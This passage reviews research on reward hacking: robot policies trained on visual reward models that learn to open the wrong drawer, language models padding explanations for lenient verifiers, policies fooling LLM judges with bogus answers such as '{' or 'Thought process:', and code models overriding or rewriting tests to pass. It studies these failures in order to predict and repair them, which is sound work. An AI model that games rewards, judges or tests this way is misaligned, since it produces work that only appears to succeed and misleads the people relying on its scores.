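When opening the wrong drawer scores 0.5, the reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, yet wrong-drawer openings still rise from 20% to 33%. The mean reward starts at only 0.28 because the robot usually achieves nothing, and both of the other outcomes replace those idle attempts. Successes start to displace wrong-drawer openings only once the mean reaches about 0.5. When the wrong drawer scores 0.7, the success rate rises at first and then collapses. Someone watching only the success rate early in training would see an improvement in both cases.

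Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same condition to explain why training on human preferences can make a language model agree more often with a user's false belief. They also note that the mean can mislead when optimization is strong, because the exponential gives increasing weight to a few very high rewards. In the previous section's mathematics example, for example, wrong answers had a mean reward of only 0.05, and their share fell from 40% to 17% at β = 0.5, but the few bogus ones pushed it back up to 48% at β = 0.25. A checker who had grouped the bogus answers separately would have seen the problem immediately.

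### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the condition to robots. Shapira and colleagues had confirmed the predicted direction for best-of-n sampling. Luo and colleagues tested it against full training and made most of their predictions before training started.

The rewards came from two visual reward models, which score camera images of a robot against its instruction. Robometer takes eight frames and outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded, and RoboReward-8B outputs a score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a diffusion policy, which produces short sequences of movements by gradually refining random noise. Training used PPO and ran for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each.

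In the drawer task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already slightly open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The simulator recorded what happened, but the reward models had no access to that record. As a control, the researchers ran the same training with the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward.

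| Reward used in training | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-object failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success to about 27% but also made the robot nearly twice as likely to open the wrong drawer. All five Robometer runs showed both increases. The control runs used the same policy, task and optimizer, so the reward must have caused the difference.

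Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from another starting policy, one already trained on learned rewards. Wrong-object failures rose again, this time by 3.8 points, but fell by 1.6 points in the control. To find the source of the change, the researchers compared the same 512 test situations before and after each of the five Robometer runs. In 302 cases a failure of some other kind became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Other cases switched between success and wrong-object failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other, so their effects nearly cancelled out. The left half of the table of worked numbers shows the same pattern, with two outcomes growing together by replacing idle attempts.

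The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm in front of a matching cabinet. The researchers ran three policies from each kind of training for 40 trials each, with no further training on the arm. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 10.0% after training on task completion and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rate between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

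### How an overall accuracy figure hid the flaw

Developers often judge a reward model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

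Both figures are correct, because the first is an average. Of the 424 failures, 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that achieved little, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of .914. The other 72 were wrong-object failures:

(352 × .914 + 72 × .539) ÷ 424 = .850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been .76. For the other starting policy, it usually did score wrong-object failures above successes. Across all the attempts in that study, including those by trained policies, the AUROC was .813 overall but .372 for successes against wrong-object failures, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

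To find out what Robometer had failed to detect, the researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. An instruction to pick up a cup brought every score close to zero, so the scores did depend on the type of task. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that opened the upper one (0.60). The scores depended on whether an attempt opened a drawer, but depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

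### The four-step check and its record

The check that Luo and colleagues propose uses only the starting policy:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the attempts they compete with.

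One pass took between 120 and 512 attempts in the studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically. On a physical robot, a person can label them by watching a few hundred videos, which is much more practical than watching every training attempt.

The last step requires some judgement about which attempts compete. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the right comparison is with the overall mean. In the second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a decoy cube that was either nearly the same red or blue. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and when the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually kept picking from the same place. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so the right comparison was with successful stacks.

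Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks if a near-red decoy was in that position, but not if the target was there. They also predicted no increase in a third setup, where the decoy was in the favoured position but was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. The policy had to choose one position for both decoy colours, and Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the target's position had the higher average score.

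| Task and reward | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward, competing attempts | Flag | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, other starting policy, Robometer* | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
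| Drawer, repaired Robometer | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The asterisks mark the two predictions that the researchers made after training. In the first section's terms, the check had five hits and four correct passes, with no false alarms or misses. The most convincing result comes from two stacking setups that differ only in which cube is in which position. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in one and disappeared in the other, as predicted.

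Nine out of nine is still a small record, because the studies cover only two tasks and eight of them use some version of Robometer. The researchers also already knew Robometer's result on the same drawer when they made their predictions for RoboReward-8B and the published recipe. The record also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If the researchers had used the overall mean for stacking too, they would have flagged the two harmless setups, where decoy stacks scored .52 and .45 but the average attempt scored only about .34 and .30.

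The check predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. With Robometer as the reward on the drawer task, the gap between the two means was .29 for one starting policy and .36 for the other, but the policy with the smaller gap had the larger increase. Luo and colleagues calculated expected sizes by reweighting the starting attempts. For the first policy, they calculated an increase of 7.2 points, while the measured increase was 10.2. But this calculation used the rise in reward from training, which is known only afterwards. It also assumes that training only changes how often existing behaviours occur, whereas their training updated all 251.7 million parameters of the part that generates movements, and updating them can produce new behaviours.

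The formula fitted better in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between calculated and measured changes in wrong-object failures was .89. Some of these runs went past the point where successes and wrong-object failures both grow. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, as in the right half of the worked example.

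Someone has to define a failure before it can be scored separately. Luo and colleagues knew that the upper drawer was a likely distraction and wrote a definition for that failure. A checker who had averaged the reward over all failures would have found a low mean and approved Robometer. Their definition still missed attempts that opened both drawers, which counted as successes. When Luo and colleagues counted those attempts separately, about half of the gain in success across eight Robometer runs came from them, compared with about a quarter in the control.

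### Repairing the reward

A flagged reward needs changing, since gentler training only delays the problem. Wrong-object failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint measured. One option is to train a success classifier on labelled attempts and use it as the reward. Training with this reward from the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but someone has to label the attempts.

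Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the camera frames again. Robometer then scored the edited frames. A robot that had pulled out the upper drawer now appeared to have done nothing, so Robometer no longer rewarded that movement. The mean reward for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19 in the drawer task and from .67 to .01 in stacking.

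Both repaired rewards passed the check, and training confirmed the result. In the stacking setup where Robometer had done harm, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, the repaired reward did as well as the simulator's own measure of completion. On the physical arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer.

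When the researchers rendered the frames a second time without moving the objects back, the wrong-object failures returned, so re-rendering alone was not enough. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. It failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The repair of moving objects back works only where a simulator can reconstruct the scene, and it assumes that moving an unnamed object never deserves credit. If the task required clearing an obstacle, putting the obstacle back could make a successful attempt look impossible.

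### Verifiers whose errors are known exactly

Luo and colleagues needed labels for a few outcomes, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* studies a case where a program can calculate the true reward for every output. The task involves authorization policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a computer can work out the decision for every one.

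A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain a decision in a few sentences. The reward was for naming the features that really caused it. A set of features is sufficient if every request that shares those values gets the same decision. It is minimal if this stops being true when you leave out any one of them. For an explanation,

precision = share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set

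recall = largest share of any one minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites

true reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation in the study cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was .375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was .55.

The researchers then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways and audited each damaged version without using a policy. They wrote test explanations that cited known features. Some were faithful, some left out reasons, some listed every feature, and others gave irrelevant reasons, no reasons or the wrong decision. They calculated two numbers from these explanations. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher reward, with ties counting as half. The signed gap is the average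 of the verifier's reward minus the true reward. They call a verifier optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

They trained the model on each verifier for 150 steps while the exact verifier measured the true reward in the background. The model started at 0.731. Where there are two final values, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier gets wrong | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps that taught nothing | Final true reward |
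|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 0 | 0 | 11 and 24 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Accepts any sufficient set, however padded | .21 | +.19 | 68 and 51 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | .19 | +.05 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | .45 | +.16 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | .08 | −.03 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | .19 | −.06 | 0 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
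| Misreads 30% | .35 | −.12 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Uses a language model to read the reasons | .09 | −.07 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Lacks one of the rules | .07 | −.08 | 16 and 4 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | .04 | +.02 | 9 and 12 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

The paper distinguishes four patterns of training behaviour. Verifiers that ignored padding led to reward hacking. The model learned to cite more and more features, and on unseen policies its explanations received 0.940 from the verifier that accepts any sufficient set, while their true reward fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave the model little information to learn from, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and most groups of outputs therefore had no differences in reward. Random misreading weakened the learning signal. The last three verifiers in the table gave rewards of the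 wrong size but usually ranked outputs in the right order, and training on them did little or no harm.

The researchers' informal guess about the language-model judge was wrong. They expected hacking because the judge was too generous on the policy's first explanations, giving 0.884 on average where the true reward was 0.731. On the test explanations, it was slightly too strict and rarely ranked them in the wrong order, and the audit correctly predicted a harmless run. Whether the judge appears too generous or too strict therefore depends on which texts are used to check it, and here the policy's own outputs would have been misleading.

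To relate the audit to the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with the control, the researchers fitted a formula:

damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps that taught something

The slope was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier did more harm for the same amount of misordering, probably because the policy could steadily move towards whatever the verifier overrated. Pessimistic verifiers still weren't safe, since misreading 30% of features did about as much damage as ignoring padding. The formula was also fitted to finished runs, and its selection errors come from an audit that the researchers ran after training, not the one they ran before it.

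### What failed to replicate

The researchers rewrote their training program in another software framework and repeated the experiment in eight more configurations, using two language models. They committed to predictions beforehand and report that nine held, six failed and one held only within the margin of error. They couldn't test their predictions for a larger model because it didn't fit in the available memory.

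The repeat runs reproduced the direction of the main result but not its size. In all ten, the verifier that ignored padding led to a lower true reward than the control, although in three of them the difference was within two standard errors. The damage averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats. For the first repeat, the formula predicted 0.311 and the researchers measured 0.084. For the verifier that checked only the decision, the formula predicted 0.389 and they measured 0.033. They tested several possible explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for the difference.

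They did find that a policy has to be competent enough to exploit a flaw. Training on the padding-blind verifier did no clear harm to a weakly prepared version of the smaller language model, but the same training caused a loss of 0.087 when the model was better prepared. Training the weak version for twice as long didn't have that effect. The optimizer also mattered. With an earlier version of the training program, which didn't limit the size of each update, the model trained with 15% misreading fell to a true reward of 0.083. An audit of the verifier alone would have given the same result however the model was prepared or trained.

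The researchers also adapted 14 real authorization policies published for cloud software. The audit gave similar readings and again flagged the padding-blind verifier as optimistic. But the real policies were so simple that the untrained model already scored 0.759, which left little room for improvement. Training on the padding-blind verifier lowered the score by 0.033, with a standard error of 0.043. By the standards of the first section, this flag counts as a false alarm so far, though tests on harder policies might confirm it.

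### What the two checks need and predict

| | Scoring the starting policy's failures | Auditing the verifier on test explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A few hundred samples | None, except for a short trial run to see how often all rewards are equal |
| Knowledge of the truth | A label for each sampled outcome | The exact true reward of each test explanation |
| Human judgement | Naming the failure and what it competes with | Choosing the kinds of test explanation |
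| Prediction | Whether a named failure will become more common | Which pattern the whole training run will follow |

For most projects, the choice of check depends on what people can find out about the true quality of an output. A person can recognize the wrong drawer in a video, but very few tasks have a program that calculates the exact quality of any output, and anyone who has one could usually train on it directly. The audit is therefore more useful for learning which kinds of verifier error are dangerous than for checking an ordinary reward model.

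If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, selection error equals 1 minus AUROC, so Robometer's selection error on the drawer task was .15 overall and .46 between successes and wrong-object failures. Selection error can hide a dangerous group of outputs in the same way that AUROC did, because it depends on how many outputs of each kind the checker includes. The padding flaw showed up in the authorization study because the researchers had deliberately written padded explanations. If only one test explanation in a hundred had been padded, the selection error would have looked harmless, just as a low average error can hide errors on rare outputs that lead to high regret.

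In the drawer case too, the sign of the gap between average reward and success rate wouldn't have shown whether a reward would do harm. Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts an average reward of .32, and the repaired version gave them .27. Both were optimistic, since only 17% of the attempts succeeded, but the repaired version did no harm. The harm depended on which failures received the extra reward. The exposure scores for language-model judges in the next section are also based on specific failures in the starting policy's samples.

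## Predicting which loophole training finds, and when, 2026

Language-model judges accept many worthless answers, but training exploits only some of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found the problem when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. They then gave ten such empty answers to a range of judges. On one set of general questions, LLaMA3-70B marked "Thought process:" correct 73% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

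Newer judges vary just as widely. Lyu and colleagues tested judges with 14 bogus answers on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4% and the other 12 answers on none. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also from 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%.

Acceptance rates alone don't show what training will do. The first section mentioned a policy that exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate original. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that the original accepted lone symbols in 24% of tests and gibberish in 21%, while the fine-tuned judge accepted lone symbols in 30% and gibberish in 11%. After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the policy began answering with "{" or gibberish. The researchers suggested that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original.

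### Exposure

Training can only reinforce a pattern that the policy produces and the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the two rates into a pattern's exposure:

exposure = outputs per training step × share of outputs showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

A pattern's exposure is the number of outputs with that pattern that earn a reward in each step at the start of training. Suppose each step has 256 outputs. In 2% of them, the only support for the answer is a claim that the policy's "advanced algorithms" confirm it, and the judge accepts 61% of these outputs. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1. Another 1% promise a proof but don't include one, and the judge accepts 90% of those, so the exposure is 2.3. Training should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

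If exploitation starts once a pattern has collected a certain number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the wait. Lyu and colleagues' runs fit this well. Their fitted formula is

first step of exploitation ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03,

which gives about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. The number of rewards needed was only roughly constant, ranging from 234 to 804.

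### Planting patterns at different rates

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 outputs. Even if a judge accepted them all, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with bogus ones. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. A judge is equally lenient towards a pattern in all three versions, so comparing them separates the effect of frequency from that of leniency.

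The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. The researchers used four judges to train all three versions on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs, and three other judges to train them on hard problems only, for nine more. The remaining three were control runs that used a policy without planted patterns. Before each seeded run, the researchers recorded every pattern's exposure. Training exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs.

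| Score | Runs in which the first exploited pattern had the highest score | AUROC for exploited against unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | .974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | .937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | .847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Can't rank patterns | .379 |

The AUROC figures come from the first 24 runs. The false-positive rate has nearly as good an AUROC as exposure, because it is enough to rule out the many patterns that a judge rejects. Exposure is more useful for predicting which of the remaining patterns training exploits first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. The 12 runs aren't fully independent tests, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies.

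Exposure also explains the difference between the two judges in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The judges accepted lone symbols at similar average rates, 24% and 30%, but differed much more on the particular string that a policy may settle on. Lyu and colleagues found that the original judge accepted "{" on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned one on 63%. On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original judge in one run, the only one with that judge in which exposure was high enough.

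Exposure predicted whether any exploitation would occur with few errors on hard problems. The lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the first 24 runs was 1.92. The researchers used this value as a threshold for the nine runs with new judges, and it gave the correct prediction in eight. In the ninth, exposure was 2.74 but no exploitation occurred.

### Predictions with one loophole closed

In four more runs, a rule rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided, as if the designer had repaired that loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth run, a fake system message had the highest exposure, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the fake message had little advantage over them, and the policy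 exploited a pattern with the third-highest exposure first.

Two of the four rules blocked the pattern that had appeared first in the original run. Exploitation then began with another pattern, only 10 steps later in one case and 20 in the other. Closing the most exposed loophole may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if the judge has others.

In the main runs, bogus answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure contradicted either the false-positive rate or the frequency. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

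| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of outputs | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promise of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
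| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, always within the range of steps the researchers had predicted. The ranges were wide (44 to 153 for the first run in the table), and exploitation always began earlier than the central estimate. The researchers had also decided to train only policies for which the prediction was stable under resampling, and they dropped another pair because its ranking was too uncertain, so the result covers only clear-cut cases.

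### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, training exploited nothing, even when a pattern had an exposure of 9.4. Part of the reason is GRPO's group-relative advantage, which for an accepted output in a group of eight is

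√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (The 7 is there because the variance is divided by 7, one less than the group size.) At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

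The judge also rejects some attempts at an exploit, and these lower its average. Counting both, the expected advantage of a pattern is roughly

(false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q)).

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the expected advantage is +0.98 if the judge accepts 21% of all outputs and −0.06 if it accepts 64%. On easy problems, the policy does slightly better on average by attempting the problem than by using the pattern. As the previous section explained, a behaviour grows when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. Multiplying the expected advantage by the pattern's frequency gives a better score than exposure (AUROC .993 versus .974). The gain comes mostly from easy problems, where exposure alone would raise false alarms.

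The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Difficulty can also affect how often a model tries an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on three text-based games, and most hacked more often as the games got harder.

Easy tasks don't protect against every kind of exploit. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts to meet stated requirements, and the reward included a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When the model had seven requirements and could gradually meet more of them, the word appeared in half the outputs after 77 steps. This took 47 steps when only the easiest requirement counted, and 38 when a text had to meet every requirement to score anything.

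The likely reason is that a text can include "silver" and still be good, while a lone "{" takes the place of a real answer. When every text meets the easy requirement, only the bonus distinguishes them. But if most answers to a mathematics problem are already correct, a bogus answer can at best match their score.

Training can also reinforce an exploit because it tends to appear in successful outputs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a chosen habit, such as self-praise or particular words, to a judge's normal score. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of their eight settings, and generally began earlier when the habit had appeared more often in successful outputs than in failed ones. In the run where hacking began last, the odds of self-praise were about half as high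 in successful outputs as in failed ones. This explanation differs from exposure but is compatible with it, since a habit that accompanies success has a higher mean reward. Wang and colleagues measured the association during the first 60 training steps, so a checker who wanted to forecast hacking would have to measure it on the starting policy instead. They attribute the lack of hacking in the other two settings to the habits being rare there, which is consistent with exposure.

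### Why a second pattern can take over

Exposure describes the start of training, and the average that a pattern has to beat changes afterwards. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the judge initially accepted about 21% of outputs. By the formula above, "Thought process:" had a higher expected advantage (about 1.6) than "{" (about 1.2), but "{" came first because the policy produced it nearly four times as often.

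Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached the 69% rate for "{", so "{" no longer had an advantage. "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, still had an advantage of about 0.4. Training began to exploit this second pattern ten steps after the first, and the second had replaced the first by step 300. Its initial exposure was 1.46, below the threshold of 1.92, so a checker who relied on that threshold would have missed the pattern that eventually dominated.

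A second pattern emerged in six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, and each time the judge was more lenient towards it than towards the first. But a pattern with a high false-positive rate can take over only if the policy is still producing it. In the first run in the table, the policy had stopped promising a proof by the time that pattern could have benefited, so the claim of "advanced algorithms" remained dominant. A checker who cares about the end of a long run should therefore also look at patterns with moderate exposure and very high false-positive rates.

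### What planted patterns can and can't show

None of the three control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation. The experiment therefore shows which of several available patterns training finds first, but not how often a model of this size would find one naturally. It used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, problems with whole-number answers and 14 patterns the researchers already knew. A larger model might find others.

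The lack of exploitation in 300 steps doesn't mean the judges are safe. Huang and colleagues planted no loophole, but their 7-billion-parameter policy still found "{" and gibberish as exploits. Prime Intellect trained a model to write forest stories with a secret bonus for one word. The word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and 48% after 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
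|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

These figures support the idea that a more frequent pattern gets exploited sooner, but the times don't follow Lyu and colleagues' formula. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" but reached half the stories only four times as fast. The formula probably doesn't apply to a different task and reward.

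A pattern absent from 4,000 samples of the starting policy could still have an exposure of up to about 0.19, with 95% confidence. At that exposure, exploitation would begin after about 1,500 steps if Lyu and colleagues' formula holds far beyond their data. That is five times as long as their runs, but the first DeepSeek-R1 model was trained for 10,400 steps.

Cheating solutions can also enter fine-tuning data without anyone planting them. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to number puzzles from a stronger model and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test. Without fine-tuning on these solutions, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning, some of the other six also learned to cheat, and two of those cheated in 80% to 90% of outputs at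 their peak. When the researchers raised the share of cheating solutions in a dataset of fixed size, cheating generally began earlier.

The kind of cheating also matched the starting policy's earlier training. A fine-tuned model cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, while a model without fine-tuning changed the target number in the puzzle. The two models also differed in size, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause of this difference. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after fine-tuning on the same data, so training on a pattern doesn't guarantee that a model will exploit it.

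### Simulating a training run

A designer who can't close a known loophole may want to know how long training can continue before the exploit dominates. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. In their main setting, the prompt states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't include the function's code. A model can write its own version that passes any solution and still receive the full reward. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the outputs are hacks. They also count correct solutions with a rigged test as hacks, so onset doesn't mean that half the solutions are wrong.

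The 325 recorded runs used 33 recipes, each a combination of starting policy, problem order and settings such as the learning rate. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same policy also reached onset at very different times under different recipes, and onset time varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe.

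SimHack simulates a run without updating a language model:

1. Sample the starting policy on every problem and estimate the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step, and draw the planned number of outcomes at random from their probabilities.
3. Calculate each outcome's GRPO advantage.
4. Use these advantages to update the probabilities on all problems. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.
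5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the planned end of the run, and note when half the outcomes are hacks.
6. Run the whole simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onset times.

Step 4 works with log-odds. For each problem, let Δ be how far the log-odds of a hack, compared with "anything else", have moved since the start. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

new Δ = Δ + η(AΔ + b),

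where η follows the learning rate. A and b depend on the sampled outcomes, with A strengthening or weakening changes that have already happened and b introducing new ones. Correct solutions have a Δ of their own. SimHack learns how outcomes determine A and b from complete reference runs, by fitting the predicted probabilities to the recorded outcomes at every step.

Suppose a problem starts with 20% correct solutions, 1% hacks and 79% other outputs. If Δ for hacks rises to 3 and nothing else changes, hacks reach 17%. If Δ then rises to 5, they reach 60%. A steady increase in log-odds can therefore look harmless for a long time before hacks suddenly become the majority of outputs.

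In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger model and trained each recipe ten times. For comparison, they predicted the median onset of five of these runs from the other five.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
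|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | .85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | .67 |

A simulation can predict onset more accurately than five real runs because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is noisy. For one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached half the outputs and the researchers then set the onset to the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. SimHack was hardly better than the real runs at predicting early onsets, measured as the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset.

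Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They simulated various orders and trained on four promising ones that they had designed by hand. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and before onset the models produced 4.7% more correct solutions without hacks. One of the standard orders puts easy problems first and led to earlier hacking than many alternatives, so the gain over a random order could be smaller. Deng and colleagues suggest that the easy-first order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with hacks. That fits Lyu and colleagues' result on difficulty.

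SimHack needs training runs of its own. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than testing three recipes once each on the larger model, at about 49 GPU-hours per run. Deng and colleagues also began by sampling 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, about a million in total, but don't report the GPU-hours for this step. The method therefore suits a designer who wants to compare many recipes. It also needs a detector for the hack, so it can forecast a known loophole but not discover a new one.

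### Which exploit comes first and when it takes over

Lyu and colleagues found that a pattern's frequency before training helps to predict exploitation, while Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over. These findings can both hold because they involve different comparisons. Exposure is used to compare several patterns within one run. The patterns share the same policy, problems, judge and learning rate, so anything that speeds up or slows down all of them leaves their order largely unchanged. SimHack compares the same kind of hack across runs, where these conditions differ.

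Even in Lyu and colleagues' own data, exposure does not always predict when exploitation begins. On easy problems, exploitation of high-exposure patterns did not rise, and in the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began about a third earlier than predicted. Exposure does account for the number of outputs per step. Raising that number from 256 to 1,024 quadruples exposure, and Deng and colleagues likewise found that more outputs per problem can make hacking start earlier. But exposure does not account for the learning rate or the order of the problems.

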